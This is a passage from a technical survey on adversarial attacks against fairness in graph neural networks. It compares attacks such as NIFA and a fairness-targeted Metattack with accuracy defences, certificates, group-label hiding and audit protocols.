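The other is to audit fairness as well as accuracy, especially before deployment, and to treat a sudden worsening from the previous version of the model as a warning. An audit would easily catch a jump like the GCN's on Pokec-z, where ΔSP rose by ten points but varied by only about 1.2 between runs. It would probably miss FairVGNN's change on Pokec-n. Luo and colleagues add that operators need to know which kind of fairness to monitor, since an audit by region would not reveal an attack on equality between men and women.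 Even when an audit finds a problem, it doesn't identify the accounts that caused it.

### Injected nodes and the certificates

ELEGANT does not cover NIFA, because it certifies fairness only against evasion attacks and does not allow for added nodes. An operator could include placeholder nodes for future accounts and mark them as vulnerable, but a single fake account with 50 links would still far exceed the four changed links that ELEGANT certified on German Credit.

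PGNNCert covers poisoning through injected nodes, but only for individual predictions and, by default, for at most 25 changes. NIFA exceeds that limit, adding 32 nodes on DBLP and 102 on Pokec-z.

### Changing the features of existing people

Much less is known about attacks on fairness that only change the features of existing nodes. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), which studies attacks on how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, gives a practical reason for concentrating on links. In a bank's fraud detection system, an attacker could fake transactions, but changing a customer's age would be harder. This depends on the feature and the platform. Social network users write their own profiles, so someone who controls existing accounts could easily change the hobbies listed on them.

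Accuracy research has also treated feature attacks as secondary. Ngo and colleagues ran feature versions of five attacks on undefended models. The attacks ranked much as they did for links, so the researchers focused on links and left closer study of features for later. The feature attacks succeeded on 94.9% of target nodes with few links but only 11.9% of those with many. Changed features, like changed links, could therefore do more harm to a demographic group with fewer links.

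A gradient attack on fairness through features is simple in principle. In its most basic form, the attacker changes the feature matrix $X$ by

$$X' = X + r \, \frac{\nabla_X b}{\|\nabla_X b\|_F}$$

where $b$ is a smoothed version of the fairness gap and $r$ is the length of the change. The gradient indicates how much each feature of each node affects the gap. For a small $r$, no other change of the same length widens the smoothed gap by more. In a GCN, changing one person's features also affects that person's neighbours, so an attacker can influence a user's prediction without editing that user's profile.

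Dong and colleagues tested ELEGANT on German Credit with a gradient-based feature attack combined with the links that FA-GNN adds. They increased both kinds of change together, so the results don't show how much of the damage came from the features.

The larger feature changes are also hard to picture as real tampering. Reversing one yes-or-no answer is a change of length 1, and length grows with the square root of the number of reversed answers, so a length of 10 corresponds to 100 reversed answers. The largest change, of length 100, corresponds to 10,000 reversed answers, or 200 for each of the 50 clients that Dong and colleagues treated as vulnerable. For numerical features such as credit amount, the same length could be large or trivial depending on how the data are scaled.

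The NIFA experiments also don't show how much of the damage comes from the links alone. Luo and colleagues removed the targeting rule, the single-group rule and the alternating training one at a time, but they didn't isolate the effect of the links by giving the fake accounts features copied from real users.

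## What accuracy attacks and accuracy defences do to fairness

Attacks designed only to cause errors also change the gap between groups, and can either widen or narrow it. Luo and colleagues tested three accuracy attacks alongside NIFA. One of the three narrowed ΔSP on one social network and widened it eightfold on another. There is less evidence on accuracy defences. One study measured how well they protect nodes with few links, but the main studies of fairness attacks did not test these defences, so their effect on ΔSP can only be inferred from how they work.

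### Three accuracy attacks on a GCN

All three attacks inject fake nodes, as NIFA does. AFGSM replaces the victim model with a linear approximation so that it can calculate harmful changes quickly. TDGIA targets nodes with few links and then optimises the features of the fake nodes. G2A2C uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to decide which nodes to create and where to link them. Each attack used the same number of fake nodes and links as NIFA, and the victim was an ordinary GCN.

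| Attack | Pokec-z, accuracy | Pokec-z, ΔSP | Pokec-n, accuracy | Pokec-n, ΔSP | DBLP, accuracy | DBLP, ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.22 | 7.13 | 70.92 | 0.88 | 95.88 | 3.84 |
| AFGSM | 67.01 | 3.07 | 68.21 | 5.35 | 95.38 | 5.44 |
| TDGIA | 62.20 | 1.66 | 63.57 | 7.28 | 93.42 | 0.93 |
| G2A2C | 39.41 | 6.89 | 34.30 | 2.23 | 86.28 | 4.21 |

On Pokec-z, TDGIA cut accuracy by nine points, but ΔSP fell from 7.13 to 1.66, so an operator who monitored only ΔSP would have seen an improvement. On Pokec-n, the same attack cut accuracy by seven points and raised ΔSP from 0.88 to 7.28. AFGSM reduced accuracy less but moved ΔSP in the same directions on these two graphs, and ΔEO did the same under both attacks. G2A2C reduced accuracy by far the most, but it changed ΔSP by at most 1.4 points on any graph. On DBLP, AFGSM's rise in ΔSP was smaller than its standard deviation of 3.5 points.

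NIFA widened the fairness gap more than any of the accuracy attacks did on all three graphs. But on Pokec-n, TDGIA and AFGSM harmed fairness more than FA-GNN, which left ΔSP at 2.64. At such a small budget, an attack that ignores the groups can harm fairness more than one that deliberately links nodes from opposite groups.

### Why the gap can move either way

As with FA-GNN's links, the effect on ΔSP depends on which group had the higher rate of positive predictions beforehand. If group 0's rate was 7 points higher and an attack shifts the difference 8 points towards group 1, ΔSP drops from 7 to 1. If the rates were equal, the same shift raises ΔSP from 0 to 8.

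TDGIA's results fit this explanation. The drop on Pokec-z corresponds to a shift of 5.5 points if the same region stayed ahead, or 8.8 if the other region took the lead. The rise on Pokec-n corresponds to a shift of 6.4 or 8.2 points, respectively. The attack may therefore have shifted the balance by a similar amount on both graphs, with the starting gap determining whether the model looked fairer afterwards. Luo and colleagues do not report which region was ahead, so their figures are not enough to confirm this.

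The size of an accuracy loss is also a poor guide to the change in fairness, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out. If the nine points of accuracy lost to TDGIA on Pokec-z were all errors in the same direction in the smaller region, which has 36% of the users, the difference between the two regions' acceptance rates would shift by about 25 points.

An accuracy attack can also narrow the gap by making outcomes worse for both groups. Suppose a model accepts 60% of one group and 50% of the other, and an attack makes it reject four out of five of the people it previously accepted in each group. The acceptance rates fall to 12% and 10%, and ΔSP falls from 10 points to 2. A low ΔSP after an attack should therefore be read alongside the acceptance rates.

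G2A2C's results suggest another mechanism. An accuracy of 39% on a two-class problem is worse than random guessing, so the attack probably reversed many predictions. Reversing every prediction would lower an accuracy of 71% to 29%. But if the two groups' acceptance rates were 60% and 50%, they would become 40% and 50%, so ΔSP would stay at 10 points.

Adding random links has a similar effect at larger budgets. In an appendix, Kang and colleagues added up to 25% more links to the Bail graph at random. FairGNN's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 88.8%, while its ΔSP stayed between 8.1 and 8.5 points. On Pokec-n, accuracy fell by about two points, and ΔSP rose from 6.7 to a peak of 10.4 before falling back to 7.5. These changes are hard to interpret because the standard deviations were about two points.

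### Metattack with a new objective

Metattack becomes a strong fairness attack when the attacker changes its objective to maximising a smoothed version of ΔSP. Zhang and colleagues made this change and used the attack to poison 5% of the links in a Facebook network of 1,045 users and a version of Pokec-z with 7,659 users.

| Victim | Facebook, accuracy | Facebook, ΔSP | Pokec-z, accuracy | Pokec-z, ΔSP |
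|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 80.3 → 79.3 | 6.3 → 33.3 | 61.5 → 60.1 | 8.4 → 44.9 |
| Regularised | 80.4 → 80.8 | 4.6 → 9.5 | 65.2 → 62.9 | 1.6 → 4.9 |
| FairGNN | 80.4 → 78.7 | 2.7 → 3.9 | 60.9 → 55.2 | 0.8 → 6.1 |
| EDITS | 79.6 → 82.0 | 1.4 → 4.5 | 62.3 → 62.7 | 3.3 → 2.8 |

The GCN lost about one point of accuracy on each graph, while its ΔSP rose to 33 and 45 points. Under G-FairAttack, the GCN's ΔSP reached only 15.0 on Facebook and was 6.2 on Pokec-z, below its starting value. The original and altered versions of Metattack use the same search through the same kinds of change, but their objectives reward different kinds of error.

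Changing the objective does not always work this well. Zhang and colleagues adapted two other accuracy attacks, PRBCD and MinMax, to a fairness objective and used them in evasion attacks on GraphSAGE on the Facebook network. ΔSP fell slightly, from 16.7 points to 15.2 with one attack and 15.7 with the other.

### Which nodes the defences protect

In *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether accuracy defences help nodes with few links as much as they help other nodes. They used the original Metattack to add 25% noisy links to three citation graphs, then compared accuracy on all test nodes with accuracy on test nodes that have at most five links. The table gives averages over ten runs. "Median" is median aggregation, applied to each feature separately.

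| Model under attack | Cora, all | Cora, few links | Citeseer, all | Citeseer, few links | Pubmed, all | Pubmed, few links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, undefended | 45.7 | 44.0 | 49.9 | 47.8 | 56.5 | 57.9 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 72.3 | 71.4 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 83.5 | 82.8 |
| SVD-GCN | 64.5 | 64.1 | 62.7 | 60.2 | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| RobustGCN | 58.2 | 56.8 | 58.1 | 56.4 | 45.0 | 43.9 |
| Median | 58.7 | 58.2 | 58.4 | 56.6 | 50.8 | 50.6 |
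| De2GNN | 75.4 | 74.9 | 71.7 | 70.8 | 84.7 | 84.9 |

Nodes with few links did worse than average under almost every defence, but by at most 2.5 points, and SVD-GCN on Pubmed is an exception. These differences look smaller than they are because most nodes have few links and therefore dominate the average. If a share $\tau$ of the nodes has few links, the difference between the well-connected nodes and the rest is

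$$a_{many} - a_{few} = \frac{a_{all} - a_{few}}{1 - \tau}$$

where $a$ is accuracy. If 80% of the nodes had few links, the difference would be about 5 points for Jaccard-GCN on Cora and 12 points for SVD-GCN on Citeseer.

The defences did not cause this inequality, though. On Cora, Jaccard-GCN raised accuracy by 26.6 points for all nodes and by 27.4 for nodes with few links, and on Citeseer by 20.3 and 21.5. Nodes with few links gained less only on Pubmed, where they gained 24.9 points and all nodes gained 27.0. They remain behind because the attack hurt them more on Cora and Citeseer, and because a GNN has less information about them to begin with.

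### De2GNN

Fang and colleagues' method, De2GNN, tries to give nodes with few links more neighbours. It first deletes links between nodes with dissimilar features, as Jaccard-GCN does, and trains a GNN on what remains. If that GNN is confident about the class of a node with few links, De2GNN links the node to those the GNN most confidently places in the same class. It also builds a second graph from the features alone, linking every node to its most similar ones, so tampered links cannot affect this graph. De2GNN then runs a separate GCN on each graph and combines the results using weights learned for each node.

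De2GNN was the most accurate model on all three graphs under attack. For nodes with few links, it beat Jaccard-GCN by 3.6 points on Cora, 1.5 on Citeseer and 2.0 on Pubmed. Deleting links contributed most to accuracy for these nodes, which fell by 9 to 12 points without that step. Without the added links, accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points, to almost exactly Jaccard-GCN's level, so the added links seem to account for De2GNN's advantage.

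The comparison somewhat favours De2GNN, because Fang and colleagues searched for its best thresholds but ran the other defences with their default settings. They also did not adapt Metattack to any of the defences, and an attacker who knew about De2GNN could try to mislead the GNN that chooses the new links.

### When few links and demographic group coincide

Groups defined by number of links are not demographic groups, and the citation graphs in this study have no sensitive attribute. The two overlap when one group has systematically fewer links, for example because its members joined a platform later or use it less. If people with similar numbers of links fare equally well in both groups, the difference in accuracy between the groups is

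$$a_0 - a_1 = (\tau_1 - \tau_0)(a_{many} - a_{few})$$

where $\tau_0$ and $\tau_1$ are the shares of each group with few links. Suppose 50% of group 0 and 90% of group 1 have few links, and the defended model is 12 points less accurate for such people. Group 1's accuracy is then 4.8 points lower.

The effect on ΔSP depends on the type of error. If group 1's additional errors are all wrong rejections, its acceptance rate falls by 4.8 points. If half its members also truly belong to the favourable class, the share of those members who are correctly accepted falls by 9.6 points.

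An operator can check for this risk without labels by counting the links in each group. The risk is greater from attacks such as TDGIA, which target nodes with few links.

### No direct test of the defences on ΔSP

The studies of FA-GNN, FATE, G-FairAttack and NIFA tested attacks on ordinary and fairness-aware GNNs, but not on Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, GNNGuard, Pro-GNN or RobustGCN. The extra victims in Kang and colleagues' appendix are FairGNN, InFoRM-GNN and a GAT, and Zhang and colleagues' appendix repeats their experiments with GraphSAGE and GAT as the underlying models. Fang and colleagues did attack accuracy defences but reported only accuracy. None of these studies gives the ΔSP or ΔEO of an accuracy defence under either kind of attack, though other studies may. Agarwal and colleagues found that RobustGCN was sometimes fairer than an ordinary GCN, but they measured this on untampered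 graphs.

The closest evidence concerns EDITS, which also cleans the graph before training, but to reduce bias. On Pokec-z, the altered Metattack raised the GCN's ΔSP to 45 points, while EDITS had a ΔSP of 2.8 points under the same attack. Zhang and colleagues explain that EDITS changes the links again after the attack, so with a strict setting it produces very similar graphs from any two tampered versions. They add that strict settings reduce accuracy because they change so much of the graph.

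This protection was not reliable. When EDITS ran with GraphSAGE instead of a GCN on the Facebook network, the same attack raised its ΔSP from 4.6 to 17.3 points, and random links raised it to 16.7. Unlike accuracy defences, EDITS uses the sensitive attribute to decide what to change, so its results are only weak evidence about those defences.

### Similarity filters: Jaccard-GCN and GNNGuard

The defences' likely effects on fairness are therefore inferences from how they work. Filters that delete links between dissimilar nodes should remove many of the links that FA-GNN adds, which join people who differ in both class and group. They should remove fewer of the links that NIFA adds, which join fake accounts to members of a single group.

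Suppose each user answers yes to 50 of 100 questions. Two strangers share 25 yes answers on average, a Jaccard similarity of 25/75, or 0.33. Two friends might share 30 (0.43), and two people from opposite classes and groups only 20 (0.25). A fake account that answers yes to exactly the 50 questions that push the model's score up also shares about 25 with a random user. Deleting links with a similarity below 0.3 would therefore remove the FA-GNN link, which joins two people from opposite classes and groups, but keep the NIFA link, which joins the fake account to a real user.

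This could differ on DBLP, where the features are 2,530 words and an author probably uses few of them. NIFA keeps each feature within the range found among real authors but does not limit how many words a fake author has. If a fake author had 500 words and a real one 20, their similarity could not exceed 0.04, so a filter would delete the link.

G-FairAttack would be harder to filter than FA-GNN. Zhang and colleagues sorted its changed links by whether the two nodes share a class and whether they share a group. In the evasion attack on Credit Defaulter, 75% joined nodes with the same class and the same group, and on Pokec-z the four types were about equally common. A similarity filter would probably miss many of these links.

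Filtering may also change fairness when there is no attack. If the features reflect the group, linked nodes from different groups look less similar, so the filter deletes more of the links between them. In Dai and Wang's copy of Pokec-z, 95.5% of links are within a region. If a filter deleted 10% of these and 40% of the links between regions, 96.9% of the remaining links would be within a region. In the NBA graph, the same deletion rates would raise the share of links within a group from 73% to 80%.

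A filter can raise sensitive homophily without increasing bias, because it also leaves each node with fewer neighbours to average over, and Jiang and colleagues' condition depends on both quantities. If we assume the groups are equal in size, filtering would lower the left side of that condition by about 5% on Pokec-z and raise it by about 40% on the NBA graph. Filters are therefore more likely to increase bias on a mixed network than on one that is already sharply divided.

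A very strict filter turns the GNN into nearly an MLP, as when GNNGuard deleted every link on Chameleon. On a social network, this might well shrink the fairness gap and lower accuracy, since Dai and Wang's MLP was fairer but less accurate than their GCN on Pokec-z.

### The other defences

On Pokec-z, SVD-GCN probably keeps the division into two regions because it is a strong pattern in the graph. FA-GNN's scattered links between regions and NIFA's few fake accounts probably contribute mostly to weak patterns, which it discards. SVD-GCN might therefore remove much of either attack and still preserve the regional division that makes an ordinary GCN treat the two groups unequally. Pro-GNN also penalises links between dissimilar nodes, so it is the most likely to remove some genuine links between groups. Neither method is practical for the full Pokec graphs.

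RobustGCN is unlikely to protect fairness, because it discounts only uncertain values and neither the FA-GNN nor the NIFA attack is designed to make the attacker's messages uncertain. It also did worse than an undefended GCN on Pubmed in Fang and colleagues' test.

Median aggregation should resist NIFA better than the other defences, because one fake account among 18 real neighbours hardly moves the median, however extreme its features are. FA-GNN at a high budget could still succeed by giving its targets more hostile neighbours than genuine ones, and Fang and colleagues' results show that the median does badly when nodes have only about four links each. The median can also reduce fairness. If a user has 19 neighbours from one region with a value of 1, and one from the other region with a value of −1, the mean is 0.9 but the median is 1. The median ignores the neighbour from the other region,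 whose influence would have brought the two groups' representations closer together.

The links that De2GNN adds could have a similar effect. De2GNN connects two people if a model places them in the same class or if they have similar features, and on a social network both kinds of link would often join members of the same demographic group.

Evidence that adversarial training protects unequally goes back further for images. In 2021, *To be Robust or to be Fair*, by Xu, Liu and colleagues, reported that it made image classifiers much more accurate and robust for some classes than for others, even when every class had the same number of training images. Cars, for instance, gained far more protection than cats. The paper proposed giving the weaker classes more weight or stronger attacks during training, and later methods have aimed to raise the accuracy of the worst class. These are classes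 of object, not groups of people, so the finding does not carry over directly to ΔSP. Adversarial training did best on graphs in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, but that benchmark would not have revealed a similar imbalance between classes or groups.

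## Testing accuracy and fairness under the same attacks

A conclusive test of a defence has to run the same attacks on the same model and measure both accuracy and ΔSP.

### The joint requirement

Let $\Phi(G)$ again be the set of graphs that an attacker can reach from $G$ within the budget. A model $f$ meets the joint requirement if

$$\mathrm{acc}(f, G') \ge a \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_{SP}(f, G') \le \eta \quad \text{for every } G' \in \Phi(G)$$

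where $a$ is the lowest accuracy and $\eta$ the widest gap that the operator will accept. Under poisoning, $f$ depends on $G'$ as well.

The requirement splits into two worst cases:

$$\min_{G' \in \Phi(G)} \mathrm{acc}(f, G') \ge a \quad \text{and} \quad \max_{G' \in \Phi(G)} \Delta_{SP}(f, G') \le \eta$$

The perturbed graph that lowers accuracy most is usually not the one that most widens the fairness gap between groups. An attacker succeeds by pushing either accuracy or fairness past its limit, so a test needs at least one strong attack on each.

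### Combining two guarantees

Because of this split, a proof about accuracy and a proof about the gap together establish the joint requirement, provided both concern the same model and the same set of graphs. If the sets differ, the combined guarantee covers only the graphs in both. For example, if one certificate allows up to four changed links among designated accounts and the other allows up to two changed links anywhere, together they cover up to two changed links among the designated accounts.

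Combining guarantees based on sampling also lowers the confidence that all of them hold. If two guarantees each hold with 70% confidence, the level in ELEGANT's experiments, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 60%, which leaves 40% confidence that both hold. Raising each to 97.5% would give 95% confidence in both.

Existing certificates do not cover accuracy and fairness for the same model under the same attacks. ELEGANT, by Dong and colleagues, certifies the fairness gap over a whole test set and returns the fairest of many noisy outputs. A smoothing certificate for single nodes applies to the majority vote for each node, and PGNNCert's applies to a vote among GNNs trained on separate subgraphs. These are different models even if they all start from the same GNN, so a proof that the majority vote stays accurate does not carry over to the output that ELEGANT selects. The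 attacks also differ, since ELEGANT covers evasion through designated nodes and PGNNCert covers poisoning.

A node-level certificate alone can bound the change in both accuracy and ΔSP, because it limits how many predictions can flip. The bound on ΔSP is loose if one group is small.

Another option is to change ELEGANT's yes-or-no indicator so that it equals 1 only if the gap is small enough *and* accuracy is high enough. The smoothing theorems apply to any yes-or-no indicator. The certified budgets would stay the same or shrink, because the stricter indicator equals 1 less often. The operator would need true labels for some of the test nodes, both to compute the indicator and to avoid selecting an output that is fair but inaccurate.

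### Models that pass by accepting everyone

A model that gives everyone the same label has no fairness gap, and no attack can change its output, so it meets any fairness limit. The accuracy limit should exclude such a model, but may fail to when the data is unbalanced.

*FairGSE* documents this problem in fairness-aware GNNs on the Credit Defaulter graph, where 78% of the labels are positive. The false positive rate is the share of negative nodes that a model labels positive. The last column gives balanced accuracy, calculated from the published accuracy and false positive rate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of positive and negative nodes that the model labels correctly.

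| Model on Credit Defaulter | Accuracy | False positive rate | ΔSP | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone positive | 78 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| GCN | 75.7 | 46.0 | 14.6 | 68 |
| EDITS | 73.4 | 42.7 | 11.5 | 68 |
| FairSIN | 77.9 | 99.8 | 0.5 | 50 |
| FairGP | 78.0 | 84.7 | 0.7 | 55 |
| FairGSE | 75.1 | 41.5 | 5.1 | 69 |

FairSIN has higher accuracy than the GCN and almost no fairness gap, but it labels nearly everyone positive. The paper describes these people as predicted defaulters, but a default rate of 78% is implausible. The positive label probably means that the customer pays, in which case FairSIN would be approving nearly everyone. Its AUROC of 72.0% is close to the GCN's 74.1%, so its scores still rank customers sensibly, but the decision threshold discards that information. A benchmark that reports only AUROC and ΔSP would not show that FairSIN labels nearly everyone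 positive.

The joint requirement therefore needs a third condition on unbalanced data, such as a minimum balanced accuracy or a maximum false positive rate.

The FairGSE method gives every link a weight between 0 and 1 and trains the weights to maximise a quantity called two-dimensional structural entropy, $H$. This is high when links are spread evenly over people and often cross between groups. A second loss keeps the reweighted graph close to the original. The paper states the bound

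$$\Delta_{SP} \le \sqrt{2\,(H_{max} - H)}$$

where $H_{max}$ is the highest possible entropy. To guarantee a ΔSP of at most 10 points, $H$ must come within 0.005 bits of the maximum, and a shortfall of half a bit or more guarantees nothing. The paper also gives a bound on the false positive rate for any classifier trained on the representations. With 22% negatives and the highest possible entropy, that bound is 18%. A classifier that accepts everyone has a rate of 100% on any graph, so the bound must depend on some further condition, and the support for the method is mainly experimental.

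The experiments show a real improvement on Credit Defaulter but a smaller one elsewhere. The abstract reports a 39% lower false positive rate than state-of-the-art methods. That figure matches the comparison with FairVGNN on Pokec-n (18.5% against 30.4%), but FairGP and FairGNN were already at about 19% on that dataset. All of these results come from untampered graphs.

### A scorecard from published results

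Luo and colleagues' results on Pokec-z are enough for a partial scorecard. Its limits are only illustrative. An attack must lower accuracy by at most 2 points, and ΔSP after the attack must be at most 10 points.

| Attack | Model | Change in accuracy | ΔSP after | ΔEO after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIFA | GCN | −0.7 | 17.4 | 15.6 | Fails on fairness |
| NIFA | GraphSAGE | −0.7 | 6.2 | 4.2 | Passes |
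| NIFA | FairGNN | +0.6 | 5.7 | 4.2 | Passes |
| NIFA | FairSIN | −0.8 | 9.5 | 10.4 | Passes |
| NIFA | FairVGNN | −0.9 | 11.0 | 9.3 | Fails on fairness |
| FA-GNN | GCN | −1.4 | 6.6 | 8.7 | Passes |
| TDGIA | GCN | −9.0 | 1.7 | 0.8 | Fails on accuracy |

The GCN meets both the accuracy and fairness limits under FA-GNN, but it fails the fairness limit alone under NIFA and the accuracy limit alone under TDGIA. FairGNN and GraphSAGE meet both limits under NIFA. Luo and colleagues ran TDGIA only against the GCN, so their results don't show whether the other models would also pass under that attack.

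Some results depend on details of the rule. FairSIN passes on ΔSP but would fail if the same limit applied to ΔEO. Its ΔSP of 9.5 has a standard deviation of 2.6 over five runs, so it could easily fall on the other side of the limit in another experiment. FairSIN also started with lower accuracy than the GCN. If the accuracy limit is set 2 points below the undefended GCN's 71.2%, FairSIN fails with 66.6% and FairGNN narrowly passes with 69.4%. This version is stricter on models that are less accurate before any attack, and it is closer to the joint requirement, in which $a$ is a fixed number.

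The limits also don't transfer between papers. The GCN's ΔSP on untampered Pokec-z is 2.3 in *FairGSE* but 10.4 in the 2024 benchmark by Dong and colleagues, where the GCN would fail even without an attack.

### Attacks on the group labels

Computing ΔSP requires knowing each person's group, and an attacker can interfere with that information without changing the graph. Lina and Silva (2023), in *Fair Graph Machine Learning under Adversarial Missingness Processes* (ICLR 2026), study an adversary who withholds some people's sensitive attributes. They argue that this is more practical than forging data, because digital signatures can reveal altered records, while a missing field looks like an ordinary fault in the data pipeline.

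Fairness methods usually impute missing groups by predicting them from features and links, as FairGNN does. The adversary chooses which groups to hide so that the imputed data looks fair. Suppose each group has 100 people and a model accepts 60 in group 0 and 40 in group 1, a ΔSP of 20 points. The adversary hides the group labels of ten accepted people in group 0 and ten rejected people in group 1, and the imputation puts all 20 in the wrong group. Each group then appears to have 50 acceptances among 100 people, so ΔSP appears to be zero, and a fairness-aware model trained on the imputed groups has no measured gap to correct. Leaving the 20 people out gives 50 of 90 against 40 of 90, a ΔSP of 11 points, which is still below the true 20.

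Lina and Silva treat the adversary's choice as an optimisation problem and prove that even a simplified version is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general. But the adversary can do well with the simple rule of hiding the groups of the people with the fewest links. A GNN has the least information about these people, so it guesses their groups worst. The adversary needs neither class labels nor group labels to apply it. In their tests, the rule made an imputation model underestimate bias more than hiding groups at random did. It also had a larger effect than targeting the combinations of class and group in the example above, probably because hiding a label helps the adversary only if the imputation then gets it wrong. The effect was largest on the NBA graph, where the discrepancy between the imputed and true bias reached 433% when only 20% of the group labels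 were known.

Their defence, Better Fair than Sorry (BFtS), assumes the worst about the missing labels. It trains three networks together:

- A GNN classifier predicts each node's class and tries to keep its representations from revealing the group. It minimises $\ell_{class} + \alpha\,\ell_{bias}$.
- A second network tries to guess the group from those representations. It maximises $\ell_{bias}$, which is high when its guesses are good.
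- An imputation GNN fills in the missing groups. It minimises $\ell_{imp} - \beta\,\ell_{bias}$, so it has to match the known groups but is also rewarded for choosing missing ones that make the classifier look as biased as possible.

In the example, the most pessimistic imputation puts the ten accepted people in group 0 and the ten rejected people in group 1. This gives a gap of 20 points, which is the true gap. Lina and Silva prove that the classifier minimises the largest ΔSP that any imputation could produce. If the true groups are among the imputations considered, the true gap cannot exceed that maximum. The proof holds for the optimum of training, which an actual run only approximates.

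Without the term $\ell_{imp}$, the imputation would be too pessimistic to be useful. If all the group labels were missing, an unconstrained imputation could put every accepted person in one group and every rejected person in the other, and only a model that treats everyone identically would have a small gap. The term prevents this by tying the imputation to patterns among the known labels. The adversary chose which labels to leave visible, so it may still have some influence.

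When the group labels of low-degree people were hidden, BFtS rarely underestimated the bias, and it usually had smaller fairness gaps than FairGNN, FairVGNN and FairSIN at a similar F1-score. Lina and Silva also ran a test without any group labels, in which the imputation learns from class labels and assumes that the disadvantaged group tends to receive the worse outcome. RNF is the only earlier method in the comparison that works in this setting. BFtS had a lower ΔSP than RNF on all six graphs, by 1.1 to 3.6 points. On Pokec-n, BFtS had a ΔSP of 4.3 and RNF had 7.6, but BFtS also had a lower F1, at 69.6% compared with 72.2%. This second test provides little evidence about robustness to an adversary, because nobody chose which labels to hide. The main experiments also left links and features untouched, so they don't show how BFtS would handle NIFA or FA-GNN combined with missing labels.

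### Conflicting definitions and more than two groups

An operator has to choose a fairness measure before setting a limit, because the measures can conflict. Suppose a model has the same true positive rate $t$ and the same false positive rate $u$ in both groups, as the criterion of equalised odds requires. If the groups' shares of true members are $b_0$ and $b_1$, then

$$\Delta_{SP} = |b_0 - b_1| \cdot |t - u|$$

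With 60% true members in one group and 40% in the other, a model that satisfies equalised odds and keeps ΔSP within 10 points can have a true positive rate $t$ at most 50 points above its false positive rate $u$. This limits its balanced accuracy to 75%. A model that doesn't satisfy equalised odds can be much more accurate. With 100 people in each group, it could accept every true member in both groups and ten of the 60 non-members in the second group. Its ΔSP would be 10 points, its ΔEO zero and its accuracy 95%, but its false positive rate would be 17% in the second group and zero in the first.

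The 2024 benchmark by Dong and colleagues shows a similar tension in practice. They ranked methods on ΔSP, ΔEO and the difference in predictive quality between groups, and concluded that one method can hardly do well on all three. FairWalk and CrossWalk, which represent nodes through random walks and ignore node features, ranked best on ΔSP and ΔEO. The GNNs FairGNN and FairEdit did clearly better on the difference in quality. Among methods for individual fairness, InFoRM, REDRESS and GUIDE were likewise each generally best on the measure they were designed for.

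*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) defines the gap for more than two groups as the largest difference in acceptance rates between any two of them, and keeps its sign to identify the favoured group. Random variation makes a limit on this gap harder to meet as the number of groups grows. If a perfectly fair model accepts half of all applicants and the test set has 50 people per group, the measured gap averages about 8 points for two groups and 15 for four. With 1,000 people per group, it averages about 2 and 3 points. A limit of 10 points therefore means little for small groups unless the test also reports the uncertainty.

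### Audits of a model whose owner hides bias

Sometimes the model's owner is the manipulator. An outside auditor can often only submit queries and read the answers. Ajarra and Basu consider an owner who changes some answers, depending on how the audit is going, to hide unequal treatment.

Their auditor submits one person from each group and learns only which of them the model favours, if any. Averaging many such comparisons gives the gap between the groups' acceptance rates. If a model accepts 70% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, it favours the person from group 0 in 42% of random pairs and the person from group 1 in 12%, and the difference is the 30-point gap. The auditor never sees individual decisions, so the method also reveals less of the model to someone who wants to copy it.

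To counter false answers, the auditor repeats each comparison with similar people and takes the most common answer. Let $p$ be the largest probability that the owner falsifies an answer and $\rho$ the largest probability that similar people would truly get a different one. The chance of a misleading answer is then at most

$$\beta = \rho + (1-\rho)\,p$$

and the vote is reliable if $\beta$ is below one half. Ajarra and Basu require $p$ and $\rho$ each to be below one half, but that is not enough. With $p = 0.4$, $\rho$ must be below about 0.17. The cost also rises steeply. With $\beta = 0.4$, 1,000 comparisons and a 5% chance of failure, their formula requires about 530 repetitions of each comparison.

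On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, the error in the estimated gap rose only from 0.019 to 0.021 when the owner falsified answers with a probability of 40%. An auditor that reconstructed the whole model had zero error with honest answers, but with falsified answers its error rose to 0.074 and the owner concealed the bias in one of five runs. These data are tables without links. On a graph, similar people would also need similar neighbours, so $\rho$ would probably be higher.

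### A test protocol

Memory and running time restrict which tests are possible. In the 2024 benchmark, NIFTY was the only fairness-aware GNN for group fairness that ran on all seven graphs. FairVGNN ran out of memory on a co-authorship graph with 39,424 authors and 5,694 features per author, and FairGNN did so on one with 129,726 authors. FATE, G-FairAttack and some accuracy defences cannot handle the full Pokec graphs. A complete test therefore needs a full-size graph for the methods that scale and a smaller sample for the rest.

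1. Set the limits before running any attack. They should cover accuracy, one chosen fairness gap and, on unbalanced data, balanced accuracy. Measure accuracy against the best undefended model, so that a defence cannot pass by starting low.
2. Use at least two graphs with real links and a recorded sensitive attribute, such as Pokec-z and DBLP. State the number of nodes and links, because graphs with the same name differ.
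3. Test accuracy defences and fairness-aware GNNs side by side, together with a plain GCN, an MLP and a model that gives everyone the same label. The MLP shows whether the links are still useful after a defence has filtered them.
4. Run accuracy attacks such as Metattack and TDGIA, and fairness attacks such as G-FairAttack and NIFA, with the same number of changed links. Add random changes as a control. For fairness attacks, push the gap in both directions, to allow for the model's existing bias.
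5. Adapt the attacks to each defence. The attacker should know about any filter or masking rule and plan around it. One objective should target accuracy and another ΔSP, because a defence can obstruct one and leave the other open. Then test every model on all the tampered graphs, including those planned against other models, which costs little extra.
6. Run evasion and poisoning separately. Under poisoning, the defender should choose settings using only the tampered graph, as an operator would have to.
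7. Hide the sensitive attributes of the people with the fewest links, train the model with what remains, and then compute the gap from the true groups. Repeat this with one of the link or injection attacks.
8. Report accuracy, balanced accuracy, ΔSP, ΔEO and each group's acceptance rate before and after every attack, and judge the model by its worst result on each measure. Cui and colleagues report accuracy for budgets from zero to 25% of the links, and the fairness gap belongs on the same scale. Give the spread over runs and use enough of them. To tell FairSIN's ΔSP of 9.5 from a limit of 10 with a margin of two standard errors would take about 100 runs. List the methods that ran out of memory or time, since a missing result is not a pass.
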